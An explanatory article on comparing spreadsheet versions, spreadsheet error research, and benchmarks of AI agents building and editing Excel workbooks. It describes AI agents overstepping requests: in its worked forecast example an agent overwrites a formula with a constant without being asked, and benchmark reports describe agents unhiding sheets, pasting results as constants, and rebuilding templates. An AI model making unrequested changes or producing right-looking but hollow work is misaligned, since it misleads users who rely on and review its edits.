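# Comparing spreadsheet versions and reviewing formula changes made by AI

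## Formulas, references and the kinds of change in a workbook

Spreadsheet comparison means finding how two versions of a workbook differ. A workbook is a file, in a program such as Microsoft Excel, containing one or more sheets, each a grid of cells. People compare versions to catch accidental edits, find when an error first appeared, or show an auditor what changed. An AI agent, a system built on a language model, can also edit a workbook, making a series of changes to carry out a request in ordinary words. The person who made the request then has to judge edits they never saw being made.

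People had trouble keeping track of spreadsheet changes before AI agents began making them. For the Delft master's thesis *Comparing Spreadsheets*, Meerkerk (2019) interviewed six people who work with spreadsheets in companies and universities. A software engineer at an investment company said that users often forget what they changed, and fear that they changed too much or overlooked something. An employee in a university's financial control department described colleagues who removed the protection from a sheet and rewrote formulas as they saw fit, often leaving it unclear what they had changed.

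### What a cell holds

A cell holds either a constant or a formula. Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel* defines a constant as a value that "isn't calculated and always stays the same". It is typically a number, a date or text that somebody typed in. A formula begins with an equals sign and computes a value from constants, functions such as SUM, and references to other cells.

Excel's file format stores a formula's last calculated value alongside its text. In the example from Microsoft's *Working with Formulas*, cell A6 has `SUM(A1:A5)` in one field and 15 in the next. Storing the result saves time because a program can open the workbook without recalculating everything. Two versions of a cell can therefore have the same value but different formulas, or the same formula but different values.

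For example, a small sales forecast might have two sheets. The first, Forecast, lists five regions in rows 2 to 6, with the four quarters in columns B to E and the year's total in column F.

| Row | A: region | B: Q1 | C: Q2 | D: Q3 | E: Q4 | F: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | North | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 460 |
| 3 | South | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 340 |
| 4 | East | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 280 |
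| 5 | Centre | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 220 |
| 6 | Coast | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 180 |
| 7 | Total | | | | | 1,480 |

The quarterly figures are constants. Everything in column F is a formula. F2 is `=SUM(B2:E2)`, F3 to F6 follow the same pattern, and the total in F7 is `=SUM(F2:F6)`.

The second sheet, Summary, has four cells. B1 is revenue, and its formula, `=Forecast!F7`, takes the total from the other sheet (the exclamation mark separates the sheet name from the cell). B2 is costs, typed in as 1,184. B3 is profit, `=B1-B2`, which gives 296. B4 is the margin, `=B3/B1`, displayed as 20.0%.

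### References and the two ways of writing them

Names such as F7 use A1 notation, which identifies a cell by its column letter and row number. A colon between two cell names makes a range, which is a rectangular group of cells. For example, F2:F6 contains the five yearly sums.

By default a reference is relative, which means Excel treats it as a position counted from the formula's own cell. If you copy `=SUM(B2:E2)` from F2 to F3, Excel writes `=SUM(B3:E3)`. Dollar signs before both the column and the row make a reference absolute, so copying doesn't change it. If someone added each region's share of the total in column G, the formula in G2 would be `=F2/$F$7`, and copying it to G3 would give `=F3/$F$7`. A mixed reference fixes only the row, as in `F$7`, or only the column, as in `$F7`.

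In A1 notation, the five yearly sums all have different texts even though they do the same thing, which makes them awkward to compare. R1C1 notation avoids this by writing each relative reference as a distance. `R[-2]C` means two rows up in the same column, and `RC[-1]` means the same row and one column to the left. A number without brackets is absolute, so `$F$7` becomes `R7C6`. In this notation, F2 to F6 all contain the formula `=SUM(RC[-4]:RC[-1])`. *Calculation View* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) explains copy-and-paste the same way, saying that Excel copies the R1C1 form of a formula because the user does not want the same literal text in the next row. A rectangle of adjacent cells with identical R1C1 formulas, such as F2:F6, is called a formula block. The total is not part of this block because its formula is `=SUM(R[-5]C:R[-1]C)`.

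### Recalculation, and the program behind the grid

A cell's dependents are the cells whose values Excel calculates from it, directly or through other cells. Forecast!B2, which holds North's first-quarter figure, has five dependents: Forecast!F2, Forecast!F7, and revenue, profit and margin on the other sheet. Costs have only two, profit and margin.

Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* explains that Excel builds a tree of which cells depend on which and uses it to set the order of calculation. When someone enters new data or a new formula, Excel marks all direct and indirect dependents as "dirty" and recalculates them in that order. If the costs change, for example, Excel recalculates profit and then margin. It does this immediately in automatic mode, but in manual mode, which people use for very large workbooks, it waits for a command. Until then, a reviewer sees old results beside new inputs.

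A workbook is a program, and the grid displays its output. As Sarkar and colleagues put it, "Spreadsheets excel at showing data, while hiding computation". The formula bar above the grid shows only the selected cell's formula. Excel can display every formula in place of its result, but Sarkar and colleagues consider this impractical because most formulas are longer than the cell is wide and Excel cuts them off. It also hides the results, so a reader can't see a formula and its value together. The grid also doesn't show which cells share a formula or how far the author meant a formula to extend, and usually there is no explicit record of that intention anywhere.

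Their remedy was a pane beside the grid that lists each block of formulas on one line. For the forecast, it would show `F2:F6 = SUM(B2:E2)`, and that one line could cover five thousand cells as well as five. When 22 people tried a prototype, the pane significantly improved their performance at writing and debugging spreadsheets, which is some evidence that hiding formulas makes those tasks harder.

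### An agent edits the forecast

Suppose the user now asks an AI agent to add a region West, with sales of 30 in each quarter, and to set costs to 1,258. The agent works through Excel's programming interface, a set of commands that other software can use to operate Excel. It inserts a new row 7 below Coast and fills it with the name West, four constants of 30, and the formula `=SUM(B7:E7)`, which gives 120. The total moves down to F8. The agent then enters 1,258 in the costs cell. Without being asked, it also replaces the formula in F4, East's yearly sum, with the constant 280.

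The example assumes that Excel does not extend any range by itself. In practice, an Excel option called "Extend data range formats and formulas" sometimes enlarges a SUM when a user adds a row at the end of the data. A forum answer in MrExcel's *Problem With Two AutoSum* describes the option's rules as arcane and says that the data must fill three consecutive cells and the user must type something into the new row.

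| Cell | Before | After the agent's edits | If done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, East's yearly sum (F4) | `=SUM(B4:E4)`, 280 | constant 280 | `=SUM(B4:E4)`, 280 |
| Forecast, total (F7, then F8) | `=SUM(F2:F6)`, 1,480 | `=SUM(F2:F6)`, 1,480 | `=SUM(F2:F7)`, 1,600 |
| Summary, revenue (B1) | `=Forecast!F7`, 1,480 | `=Forecast!F8`, 1,480 | `=Forecast!F8`, 1,600 |
| Summary, costs (B2) | 1,184 | 1,258 | 1,258 |
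| Summary, profit (B3) | `=B1-B2`, 296 | `=B1-B2`, 222 | `=B1-B2`, 342 |
| Summary, margin (B4) | `=B3/B1`, 20.0% | `=B3/B1`, 15.0% | `=B3/B1`, 21.4% |

The user asked for a change that should have raised the margin, and the sheet shows a fall of five percentage points.

### The kinds of change

Meerkerk counted 112 operations in Excel that modify a workbook, from typing a value to protecting a sheet. For comparing versions, the thesis narrows these to 28 types of change in three categories: data (the constants), model (the formulas) and structure (where things are located). The forecast needs only a few of these types, plus one that no such list includes.

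The *inserted row* is a structural change. By itself, it adds an empty row and moves the total from row 7 to row 8, without changing any value or any formula that somebody wrote. Anyone comparing the two versions has to recognise that the new row 8 is the old row 7. This step is called alignment, and it is a separate problem. Filling in West's row then adds data and one formula.

The new costs figure is a *changed constant*. This is the simplest kind of change and the easiest to see in the grid, because when a cell holds a constant, its content and displayed number are the same.

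F4 is now an *overwritten formula*, a cell that used to hold a formula and now holds a typed constant. Meerkerk classifies this type under both data and model, which makes sense because a value has appeared and a calculation has gone. The formula block has also split, with F2:F3 and F5:F7 still sharing one R1C1 formula and a plain number between them. The number is correct for now, but East's quarters no longer have any dependents. If someone later raises East's first quarter from 60 to 90, the yearly sum will stay at 280 when it should be 310, and the total, the profit and the margin will all be calculated without the extra 30.

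Revenue on the Summary sheet has an *adjusted reference*. The agent did not edit this cell. Excel changed `=Forecast!F7` to `=Forecast!F8` because the total had moved, so the formula still refers to the same total. Unlike copying, an insertion also shifts absolute references, so `$F$7` would have become `$F$8`.

Whether this adjustment happens depends on the tool the agent uses. Excel's own interface makes it, and Microsoft lists it among the key points of the command for inserting cells. Other tools edit the file without Excel, such as the Python library openpyxl. According to openpyxl's *Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells*, the library does not manage dependencies such as formulas when rows are inserted or deleted. Without extra code, revenue would still read `=Forecast!F7`, and F7 now holds West's yearly sum. After the next recalculation, the Summary sheet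 would show revenue of 120 and a margin of about minus 948%, a far worse result but one that is hard to overlook.

The total is an example of a *range that fails to grow*. Excel expands a range when a new row is inserted inside it, so if the agent had put West between Centre and Coast, the formula would have become `=SUM(F2:F7)` and included West. The agent put West directly below the range instead, so the total leaves it out. Microsoft's *SUM function* warns that this case leaves the user with "incomplete results that you might not catch". The formula's text is unchanged in A1 notation, but in R1C1 notation it has gone from `=SUM(R[-5]C:R[-1]C)` to `=SUM(R[-6]C:R[-2]C)`, because the range now ends two rows above the total.

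Finally, profit and margin show *propagated values*. Their formulas did not change, but profit fell from 296 to 222 and margin from 20.0% to 15.0% because costs changed.

These kinds of change are either direct or propagated. A direct change is one the editor made to the content of a cell or the structure of a sheet. Here, the direct changes are the inserted row with its contents, the new costs, and the overwritten sum. A propagated change is a value or reference that changed as a result. Meerkerk mentions a single inserted row that causes 10,000 cell changes, and argues that a comparison should report only the user's actions. That is right for keeping a record of edits, but a manager reading the forecast cares most about the margin, which is a propagated change.

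The total fits in neither category, because the agent did not edit it and its value did not change. The fault is that its formula should have changed but did not. A complete and accurate list of the agent's direct changes would include the overwritten sum in F4 but not the total.

### Faults that leave the numbers alone

Neither of the agent's two faults changes a displayed number. East still shows 280, and the total still shows 1,480. On the Summary sheet, costs rose by 74, profit fell by 74, and 222 divided by 1,480 is 15.0%. A user who checks this arithmetic will find it correct and may well conclude that higher costs explain the lower margin. The only visible clue is on the other sheet, where a region with sales of 120 has appeared above a total that did not rise.

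Excel checks formulas in the background and puts a small triangle in the corner of a suspicious cell. One rule, described in Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel*, looks for formulas that omit neighbouring cells. Microsoft's example, a SUM that stops three rows short of its own cell, has almost the same layout as the forecast. But in *Excel, what's occurrin' 3*, an article for the accountancy body ICAEW, Hurst (2025) inserted a row directly above two totals, one of typed numbers and one of formulas, and Excel marked only the total of typed numbers. Column F of the forecast consists of formulas, including West's sum, so on this evidence Excel would not mark the total in F8.

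Excel would probably not flag the overwritten sum either. Its rule for typed data in a column of formulas applies to tables, which are ranges the user has converted with the Table command. For ordinary ranges, Microsoft lists a rule that compares a formula with the formulas around it, but F4 no longer contains a formula. Tables would also help with the total. Hurst recommends them because a SUM over a table column should include new cells directly below the column, whether they hold numbers or formulas. But many workbooks consist of plain ranges, and there the reviewer has to look at the formulas.

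## How often spreadsheets are wrong and how many errors reviewers find

People make the same mistakes as the agent. Panko (2000) reports in *Spreadsheet Errors* that, in a survey of an Australian mining company's workbooks, about 30% had a formula that someone had overwritten with a number. Researchers use field audits, in which an expert inspects workbooks that an organisation uses, to measure how often workbooks are wrong. To measure how many errors people find, they use inspection experiments, in which participants check a workbook with planted errors.

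### What a cell error rate counts

An audit can report the share of workbooks with at least one error, or the cell error rate, which is the share of formula cells that contain an error. The cell error rate depends heavily on how the auditor counts. After the agent's edits, the forecast has nine formulas, and one of them, the total, is wrong, so the rate is about 11%. Revenue, profit and margin also show wrong numbers, but their formulas are right, and Panko counts only original errors, not the wrong numbers they cause. A strict count also leaves out the overwritten sum in F4 because the cell no longer holds a formula. An auditor who divides by all filled cells, including labels and typed numbers, would get a much lower rate from the same workbook.

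### The audits that Panko collected

Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, has collected field audits since the 1990s, and the most quoted figures come from seven of them. The accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand checked 23 workbooks, and another, KPMG, checked 22. Butler described the British customs and tax authority's audits of seven workbooks. Hicks reported on a large capital budgeting workbook at the telephone company NYNEX, which teams of three inspected module by module. Lukasik checked two workbooks by rebuilding them in a financial modelling language, and Clermont and colleagues used auditing software on three workbooks from an industrial firm. Lawrence and Lee reported on 30 project-finance models that the consultancy Mercer Finance and Risk Consulting had reviewed.

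Powell, Baker and Lawson reviewed these audits one by one in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008). The table combines their account with Panko's notes on what each auditor counted.

| Audit | Workbooks | Share with errors | Cell error rate | What the auditor counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | 1.2% of cells | original errors |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | none given | results off by at least 5% |
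| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | none given | "major" errors |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | 100% | 2.2% and 2.5% of cells | original errors |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | 0.4% of formula cells | errors that raised the tax due |
| Clermont and colleagues, 2002 | 3 | 100% | 3.0% of cells | irregularities that the developer accepted as errors |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | 100% | 6.9% of unique formulas | issues raised at the first review |

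These audits found errors in 94% of 88 workbooks. The average cell error rate was 5.2% across the 43 workbooks for which a rate is available.

Older audits found far fewer faulty workbooks. Panko's list from 2000 covers 367 workbooks, of which only 24% had errors. Of the 367, 273 came from small-business tax returns, where the auditors counted only errors large enough to require more tax and found them in 11%. Powell and colleagues describe another early audit, in which one person spent about two hours on each of 20 company workbooks and found errors in five. Panko bases his averages on the later audits because he thinks methods improved after 1995.

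### Objections to the averages

Powell and colleagues do not think these audits can support a reliable estimate. Three of the seven sources are unpublished, and most give little or no detail about what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for errors. The samples are small, and the auditors rarely described the workbooks in them, so readers can't tell which other workbooks the results apply to.

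Their most damaging objection concerns Lawrence and Lee, whose 30 models make up 70% of the sample behind the 5.2%. Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% is the share of unique formulas (those that are not copies of another) about which the auditors raised an issue with the developer. Lawrence and Lee did not define an issue or say how many issues turned out to be errors. The figure also comes from the first version of each model, and developers revised the models six times on average before they were complete. Excluding these 30 models lowers the weighted average from 5.2% to about 1.3% for the remaining 13 workbooks.

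Clermont and colleagues found 1,832 faulty cells among 60,446, but only 241 of them (0.4% of all the cells) had a quantitative error, one that makes a number wrong in the current version. The rest had qualitative errors, such as risky design, which may cause a wrong number later.

Panko also relies on laboratory experiments, in which participants build a small spreadsheet from a written problem. Across 14 such studies with 967 people working alone, the average cell error rate was 3.9%. Powell and colleagues doubt that this rate applies to real workbooks, which are typically larger, take a team much longer to build, and are used repeatedly. Repeated use gives people chances to notice errors that they would not get in a one-hour exercise.

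### The audits by Powell, Baker and Lawson

The same three researchers, Powell, Baker and Lawson of Dartmouth College, then ran audits with published rules. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008) describes how trained students and recent graduates audited 50 finished workbooks from companies, public bodies and the web. The auditors ran two software tools, followed up the suspicious cells, and then read the formulas they had not yet reviewed. They found errors in 47 of the 50 workbooks, again 94%, and in 4,855 of 270,722 formulas, or 1.79%.

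That count of 4,855 cells includes 2,111 with hard-coded numbers, which are constants typed inside a formula, as in `=B2*1.05`, where the growth rate should have its own cell. Hard-coding is risky, but the result may well be correct. Without those cells, the rate is about 1%.

The auditors could not ask the developers what a formula was meant to do, so they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they were not sure it was wrong. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell, Lawson and Baker checked suspected errors with the developers. Volunteers at five organisations each supplied a workbook, 25 in all, and two researchers audited each one independently before discussing every issue with the workbook's developer. Of the 381 issues, 117 were errors, and 16 of the 25 workbooks (64%) contained at least one. Fewer than a third of the issues were errors, which suggests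 that Lawrence and Lee's 6.9% could overstate the error rate considerably.

The researchers also corrected each error and recorded how much the result changed. For 47 of the 117 errors, the correction did not change the result, often because the wrong cell and the right cell happened to contain the same value. The sum that the agent overwrote in F4 would fall into this group, since restoring the formula gives 280 again.

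The other 70 errors did change a result. Most changed it by less than 10%, but four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest in dollar terms was over $100 million. Quality varied widely between organisations. At one small consulting company, the researchers found no errors in any of the five workbooks.

### Panko's reply

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, argues that the audits of the 50 workbooks missed errors. Those audits took 3.25 hours per workbook on average, and Panko puts their cell error rate at 0.9%, excluding hard-coding. The inspections that found rates of 1.2% to 2.5% took about a person-week per workbook. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) also criticizes how little time the audits took and adds that the inspectors simply received the workbooks. It acknowledges that Powell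 and colleagues never claimed to find every error.

The complaint that the audits were too short applies more to some workbooks than to others. Panko cites a rule from software engineering that inspectors should read no more than about 100 lines of code an hour. The median workbook among the 50 had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 unique ones, depending on the tool used to count them. At 100 unique formulas an hour, reading them takes one or two hours, so 3.25 hours does not seem too short. But one workbook had up to 4,081 unique formulas, which would take about 41 hours at that pace, and the longest of the 50 audits lasted 15.3 hours.

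Panko is right that an audit counts only the errors it finds. He suggests having several inspectors work separately and each list the errors they find. The less their lists overlap, the more undetected errors probably remain. Powell and colleagues had two people audit each of the 25 workbooks separately, but published only the pooled results.

Neither side's evidence suggests that errors are rare. A large workbook probably contains at least one, though nobody knows the cell error rate precisely. In 2000, Panko made the stronger claim that an error almost anywhere in a spreadsheet will produce an incorrect bottom-line value. In the 25 workbooks, however, 40% of the confirmed errors changed no result. Many of the workbooks calculated hundreds or thousands of separate results rather than a bottom line.

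### From a cell error rate to a whole workbook

Even a low cell error rate can make a workbook very likely to contain an error. If each formula is wrong with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a workbook with *n* formulas contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a cell error rate of 1%, this probability is about 22% for 25 formulas, 63% for 100, and over 99% for 500.

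However, errors in copied formulas are not independent. If someone writes a wrong formula in F2 and copies it down to F6, all five cells are wrong. If the first formula is right, the copies usually are too. Suppose the 100 formulas form ten blocks of ten copies, and each block has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The expected share of wrong cells is still 1%, but the chance of at least one error falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

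In the audit of 50 workbooks, Powell and colleagues counted each mistake as one error instance, however many cells repeated it. The 4,855 wrong cells came from 483 instances, an average of about ten cells per mistake and one instance for every 560 formulas. If instances occurred independently at this rate, a workbook of the median size, with 1,294 formulas, would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one. Without the hard-coded numbers, the chance is about 76%. Copying makes the simple calculation too pessimistic, but a workbook of this size is still more likely than not to contain an error.

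An overwritten formula usually affects one cell in a block and leaves the others correct. A reviewer who checks only the first formula in the column and assumes the rest are copies will miss it.

### How many errors inspectors find

In code inspection, a software engineering method, a team reads a program line by line, or every formula in a spreadsheet. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students inspected it alone and then again in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, and groups found 83%.

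The groups did better only because they pooled what their members had already found. No group found a new error during its meeting, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) produced almost the same figure without any meetings, by combining the results of every possible set of three students who had worked alone. On average, a set of three would have corrected 81% of the errors.

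If three people each found 63% of errors and missed the rest purely by chance, together they would miss only 0.37^3, or 5%. In fact they missed 17%, because some errors are hard for everyone. A second reviewer therefore helps less than this calculation suggests. However, Panko (2007) reports in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that the groups gained most on the errors that individuals found hardest.

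Panko divides errors into three types. Mechanical errors are slips, such as typing mistakes or references to the wrong cell. Logic errors are wrong calculations, and omission errors are things the model should include but doesn't. Summarizing the inspection results, he reports that reviewers found close to 90% of mechanical errors in short formulas, but a far lower share of mechanical errors in long formulas and of logic and omission errors.

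The agent's faulty total, `=SUM(F2:F6)`, is hard to place in this scheme. A wrong range in a short formula should be easy to spot, but this formula looks normal on its own. The reviewer has to notice that West is missing, and people are poor at noticing omissions.

Other experiments give lower figures even for simple errors. Panko describes one by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Seven of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and three of those had rates below 10%. More than 40% of the participants missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. Across nine inspection experiments with over 1,000 participants, the average detection rate was 60%.

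Experience with spreadsheets does not seem to help reviewers much in finding errors. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, participants found 56% of the errors on average. Certified accountants found slightly more than business students. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

A reviewer who finds 60% of errors on average is unlikely to find all of them. If a workbook contains five errors and the reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the reviewer finds three on average and has about an 8% chance (0.6^5) of finding all five. At the 83% rate that Panko's groups achieved, that chance is still only 39%. It is lower when some errors are harder to find than others. If the reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of four errors and a 20% chance of finding the fifth, the average is still 60%, but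 the chance of finding all five drops to about 5%.

Users reviewing an agent's edits could do worse or better than the participants in these experiments. The participants knew they were looking for errors and had to read the whole spreadsheet, so a busy user who glances at the result may find far fewer. But a user with a list of changed cells has much less to read. Powell and colleagues noticed that most developers quickly recognised a faulty formula as an error once someone pointed it out. For these developers, at least, the difficulty was finding the formula, and a good comparison of two versions can help with that.

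### Overconfidence

People who build spreadsheets greatly underestimate their chance of error. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, participants built a spreadsheet and then estimated their chance of having made a mistake. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. When Panko later asked in class who thought they were among the 14% with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands. The participants were students, though Panko points to similar overconfidence among experts in other fields.

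The students in the code-inspection experiment were also overconfident when they inspected alone. Panko attributes this to people remembering the errors they find and having no way of knowing how many they missed. Finding two errors therefore feels like evidence of a thorough review, although it might equally mean the workbook has many more. He recalls developers who could not see how their spreadsheet could contain an error after they had spent "so much time" testing it. When he asked whether testing took 20% to 40% of their working time, a share he considers realistic, they typically thought the idea was crazy.

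Many of the developers whom Powell and colleagues interviewed were not especially surprised to hear of a possible error. Some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had accepted it because it gave the right answer. Others said that the result was close enough or that nobody used it any more. So owners sometimes know about the errors that remain in their workbooks. But a flawed formula that gives the right answer today can give a wrong one after the next edit, and the person who makes that edit may not know about the flaw.

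### Errors that arrive with an edit

In an experiment by Teo and Tan, summarised by Powell and colleagues, participants built a spreadsheet and then changed some of its inputs to answer what-if questions. This made it possible to distinguish original errors from those introduced later, which an audit of a finished workbook can rarely do. During the second exercise, participants corrected 39% of their earlier mechanical errors and 30% of their logic and omission errors, but they introduced enough new errors of all three types that the total rose.

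Some mistakes of this kind have had consequences outside the laboratory. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group keeps a public list of dozens of spreadsheet failures, and Powell and colleagues repeat a few of them. In one, some candidates for police officer jobs were told they had passed a test they had failed, because somebody had sorted the spreadsheet improperly. If someone sorts a column of names without the scores beside it, for example, names can end up next to other people's scores. A check of individual values wouldn't find this error, because every name and score is still genuine.

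In another case, a school lost £30,000 because its budget came out too low. Someone had entered numbers as text, and Excel's SUM function ignores text in the cells it adds. Powell and colleagues estimate that perhaps 80% of the cases on the list involve a faulty formula, but these two could have happened without one, so a reviewer who looked only at changed formulas could have missed both.

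## What AI agents get wrong when they build and edit spreadsheets

Researchers test AI agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Many spreadsheet benchmarks compare the values in the finished workbook with those in a correct one. In the forecast, this method would catch the total, which shows 1,480 instead of 1,600, but miss the overwritten sum in F4, because that cell shows the right number.

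Some benchmarks test writing a single formula, others building a whole workbook from scratch, and others editing an existing one. Editing matters most to a reviewer comparing two versions, because it is the only one of these tasks that can damage something that already worked, and it also seems to be the least researched.

### How a right number can hide a wrong formula

Suppose the user asks for West's sales over the last three quarters. The correct formula is `=SUM(C7:E7)`. One agent writes `=SUM(B7:D7)`, which covers the wrong three quarters, and another types the number 90. West sells 30 in every quarter, so all three cells show 90. If the user later changes West's fourth-quarter sales to 50, the correct formula will give 110 and the other two cells will still show 90.

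*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) reports both faults in workbooks from the web version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In one workbook, a calculation over the previous four quarters used a range that was off by one, but the quarterly figures were so close together that the result still matched the expected value. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the agent did the calculation outside Excel and pasted in the correct results as constants.

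### Single formulas and small models

*Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili, 2026) tested Excel AI, an add-on to ChatGPT, on eight short problems. The easiest asked for the area of a room, which needed only one formula. The others asked what a man spends on apples in a month. The researchers checked whether the numbers were right, whether each input had its own cell, and whether the spreadsheet used formulas for every calculation. Seven of the eight spreadsheets passed.

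In the eighth spreadsheet, the daily costs were typed numbers. Beside them, a stray column of formulas multiplied each day's cost by the number of apples a second time. The total added up this column, so it showed 1,351.9 instead of 160.09, the sum of the daily costs. When the researchers ran the same prompt again, they got different spreadsheets.

The researchers then tried the Wall task, a paragraph-long exercise that Panko had used with students, in which a builder prices a wall in lava rock and in brick. They instructed Excel AI to use cell formulas, but Excel AI returned the correct prices with no formulas at all. It offered to make the spreadsheet "dynamic", and when the researchers accepted, it produced a nearly perfect model. They repeated the task without the instructions about formulas and accepted the same offer. This time the file opened with an error message, and some formulas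 were wrong or missing.

These were only a handful of runs, and Excel AI used ChatGPT-4o, which is much older than the best models in the other 2026 studies. The experiments show that results can vary a lot from run to run, but we can't use them to estimate how often current agents fail.

### Building a workbook from nothing

*SpreadsheetArena* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models through blind votes. Each model produced a whole workbook in one go, and voters chose between two workbooks without knowing which models had made them. The researchers collected 4,357 votes and looked for features that the winning workbooks had in common.

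Voters favoured workbooks with more text and more coloured cells, and marked down those with visible formula errors. Constants typed inside formulas had no significant effect on the vote, so a model can rank highly while producing workbooks that are hard to update. Five people with financial modelling experience also rated 104 of the finance workbooks. Their average rating was 2.87 out of 5, and fewer than a quarter of the ratings were 4 or higher.

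To find out why workbooks lost, the researchers had another model, GPT-5 mini, label the faults in each losing workbook. One label, "integrity failure", covers workbooks that look plausible but can't be trusted, for example because the results don't change when an input does. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest win rate, 83.5%. In the results table, 74% of its losing workbooks had an integrity failure and 52% had a numerical error. The paper's text swaps these two figures, but the table is more likely to be right because integrity failures are more common than numerical errors for all 16 models.

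The researchers labelled only losing workbooks, so the 74% is not the share of all Claude's workbooks with an integrity failure. Many winning workbooks may have had the same fault, since voters did not penalise typed constants.

Yen and colleagues tested more than 18 agents on harder tasks, taken from financial modelling competitions and a training course for bankers. Some of the agents were built on newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each workbook's accuracy, formulas and formatting, and agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 judgements. The best score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard tasks, which a recent graduate could not do without help.

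One very easy task asked for a company's cash after a change in what its customers owed. All four working agents that the researchers compared made the same mistake, answering $1,275 instead of $1,375. Asking a second model to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than expected, just as a second human reviewer tends to miss the same hard errors the first one missed.

### Editing an existing workbook

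*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 321 business tasks, in which they complete a workbook, correct it or add charts. On average, a workbook has about 12 sheets and a task requires changes to 594 cells. The eight models tested include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the newer models tested in *MBABench*.

The benchmark has two main scores. One measures what share of the cells that had to change ended up with the right value. The other measures what share of workbooks had every cell right, including cells that should have stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall on both.

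| Task for Claude Opus 4.6 | Target cells with the right value | Workbooks with every cell right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a simple template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Complete a financial model | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Find and repair errors | 50.4% | 12.0% |

The average financial model had 1,165 target cells, so an agent that got 90% of them right would still get about 120 wrong. The table does not show how often the agent damaged other cells. One wrong target cell is enough to fail a workbook, even if the agent left everything else alone.

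Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, scored damage separately. They gave three products (WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex) 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and documents. For each task, they listed what had to change and what had to stay the same. One task required agents to correct California's January electricity figure in both a workbook and the slides based on it, while leaving the original source records unchanged.

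Codex made every requested change on the 50 easy tasks. The only files that failed were eight of the 20 spreadsheets, each because a hidden sheet had become visible. The change may be harmless, but the user had not asked for it and might not want colleagues to see that sheet.

The 70 medium tasks mixed the three file types. Codex made all the required changes in 49 of them, but five of those 49 (10%) failed another check, usually because something else had changed. WorkBuddy made all the required changes in 45, and eight of those (18%) failed another check. No product passed every check on any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which involved a workbook, a presentation and a document.

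An average score can hide this kind of damage. On the easy spreadsheet tasks, Codex and WorkBuddy both averaged 96 out of 100, but WorkBuddy passed 19 of the 20 tasks and Codex passed only 12.

These percentages are rough. No independent person confirmed the automatic checker's verdicts, and it rejected at least one correct figure because its reference figure had fewer decimal places. Some products also had more attempts than others, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them.

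The studies differ in what they can detect:

| Study | Main task | Scores final values? | Scores formulas? | Scores changes outside the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Building small models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kundurthy and colleagues | Building workbooks | Through fault labels and expert ratings | Through fault labels and expert ratings | No |
| Yen and colleagues | Building financial workbooks | Yes | Yes | Not separately |
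| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Completing and repairing workbooks | Yes | Not separately | Only as part of the whole-workbook score |
| Wu and Wu | Editing office files | Yes | In some tasks | Yes |

### How the editing route matters

Excel adjusts references when a row moves, but libraries such as openpyxl do not. An agent can edit a workbook through either, and many use openpyxl. *SpreadsheetBench 2* provides it to every model, and Yen and colleagues report that Claude's web version used it.

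When an agent deletes a row with openpyxl, the library doesn't update the formulas affected by the change. If the agent deletes East's row from the original forecast, Centre moves up to row 4, but its yearly sum is still `=SUM(B5:E5)`, which now adds up Coast's sales. The total moves up to F6 and is still `=SUM(F2:F6)`, so it includes itself. The agent has to write extra code to correct every affected formula, including those on other sheets.

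*Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) calls this approach brittle for small and medium-sized models and gives the agent ready-made spreadsheet commands instead. To fill a column, the agent supplies the formula for the top cell, and the command adjusts the references for each row below. Another command empties cells without removing their rows, because models often confuse clearing cells with deleting them.

The route also affects recalculation. Some financial models deliberately contain circular references, where, for example, interest depends on debt and debt depends on the cash left after paying interest. Excel can solve these loops by repeating the calculation until the numbers settle. Claude's web version recalculated with LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, and Yen and colleagues report that this setup could not handle the loops. In one workbook with 1,782 formulas, it produced 1,044 errors.

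Claude's web version also received workbooks as uploaded files and often built a new workbook instead of editing the original. In one task it only had to fill in some blanks and update some numbers, but it rebuilt the whole template. Even if the result is correct, comparing it with the original could produce so many differences that the reviewer can't find the few that matter.

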